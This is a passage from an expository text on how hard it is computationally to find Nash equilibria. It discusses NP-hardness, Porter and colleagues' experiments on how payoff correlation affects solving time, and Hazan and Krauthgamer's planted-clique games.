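This argument also weakens the idea that players coordinate on an equilibrium because it is obviously good for everyone. That is plausible in the stag hunt, where players can see all the payoffs at a glance, but in a game with thousands of strategies, someone would first have to find the good equilibrium.

NP-hardness rules out only an efficient method that works for every game. The games in the proofs encode logical formulas or graphs, and the games people face in practice may be much easier. Experiments by Porter and colleagues give this view some support. Most classes of games in their collection often had a pure equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm does not look for small supports, but the equilibria it found still used, on average, at most ten of each player's 300 strategies.

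In the same experiments, Porter and colleagues also found hard games by varying the correlation between the two players' payoffs from 1, where their interests coincide, to −1, where the game is zero-sum. The running time of their search rose sharply as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3. At −0.9, neither algorithm solved a single game within 30 minutes. Such games have fewer equilibria, and their supports tend to contain about half of the strategies, the size at which there are the most possible supports. At exactly −1, however, linear programming solves the game easily.

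Moreover, these experiments measured the time needed to find any equilibrium. A game with a pure equilibrium is easy by that standard, but the pure equilibrium may not be the best one, as in the version of chicken above. Finding a better one can still be hard, as in the satisfiability game.

Some evidence of hardness does not depend on worst cases. If the planted clique conjecture is true, most of the games that Hazan and Krauthgamer build from random graphs are hard, even when an approximate equilibrium with near-best welfare is enough. But these games are so large and artificial that we can infer little from them about how hard it is to find the best equilibrium in a typical market or auction.
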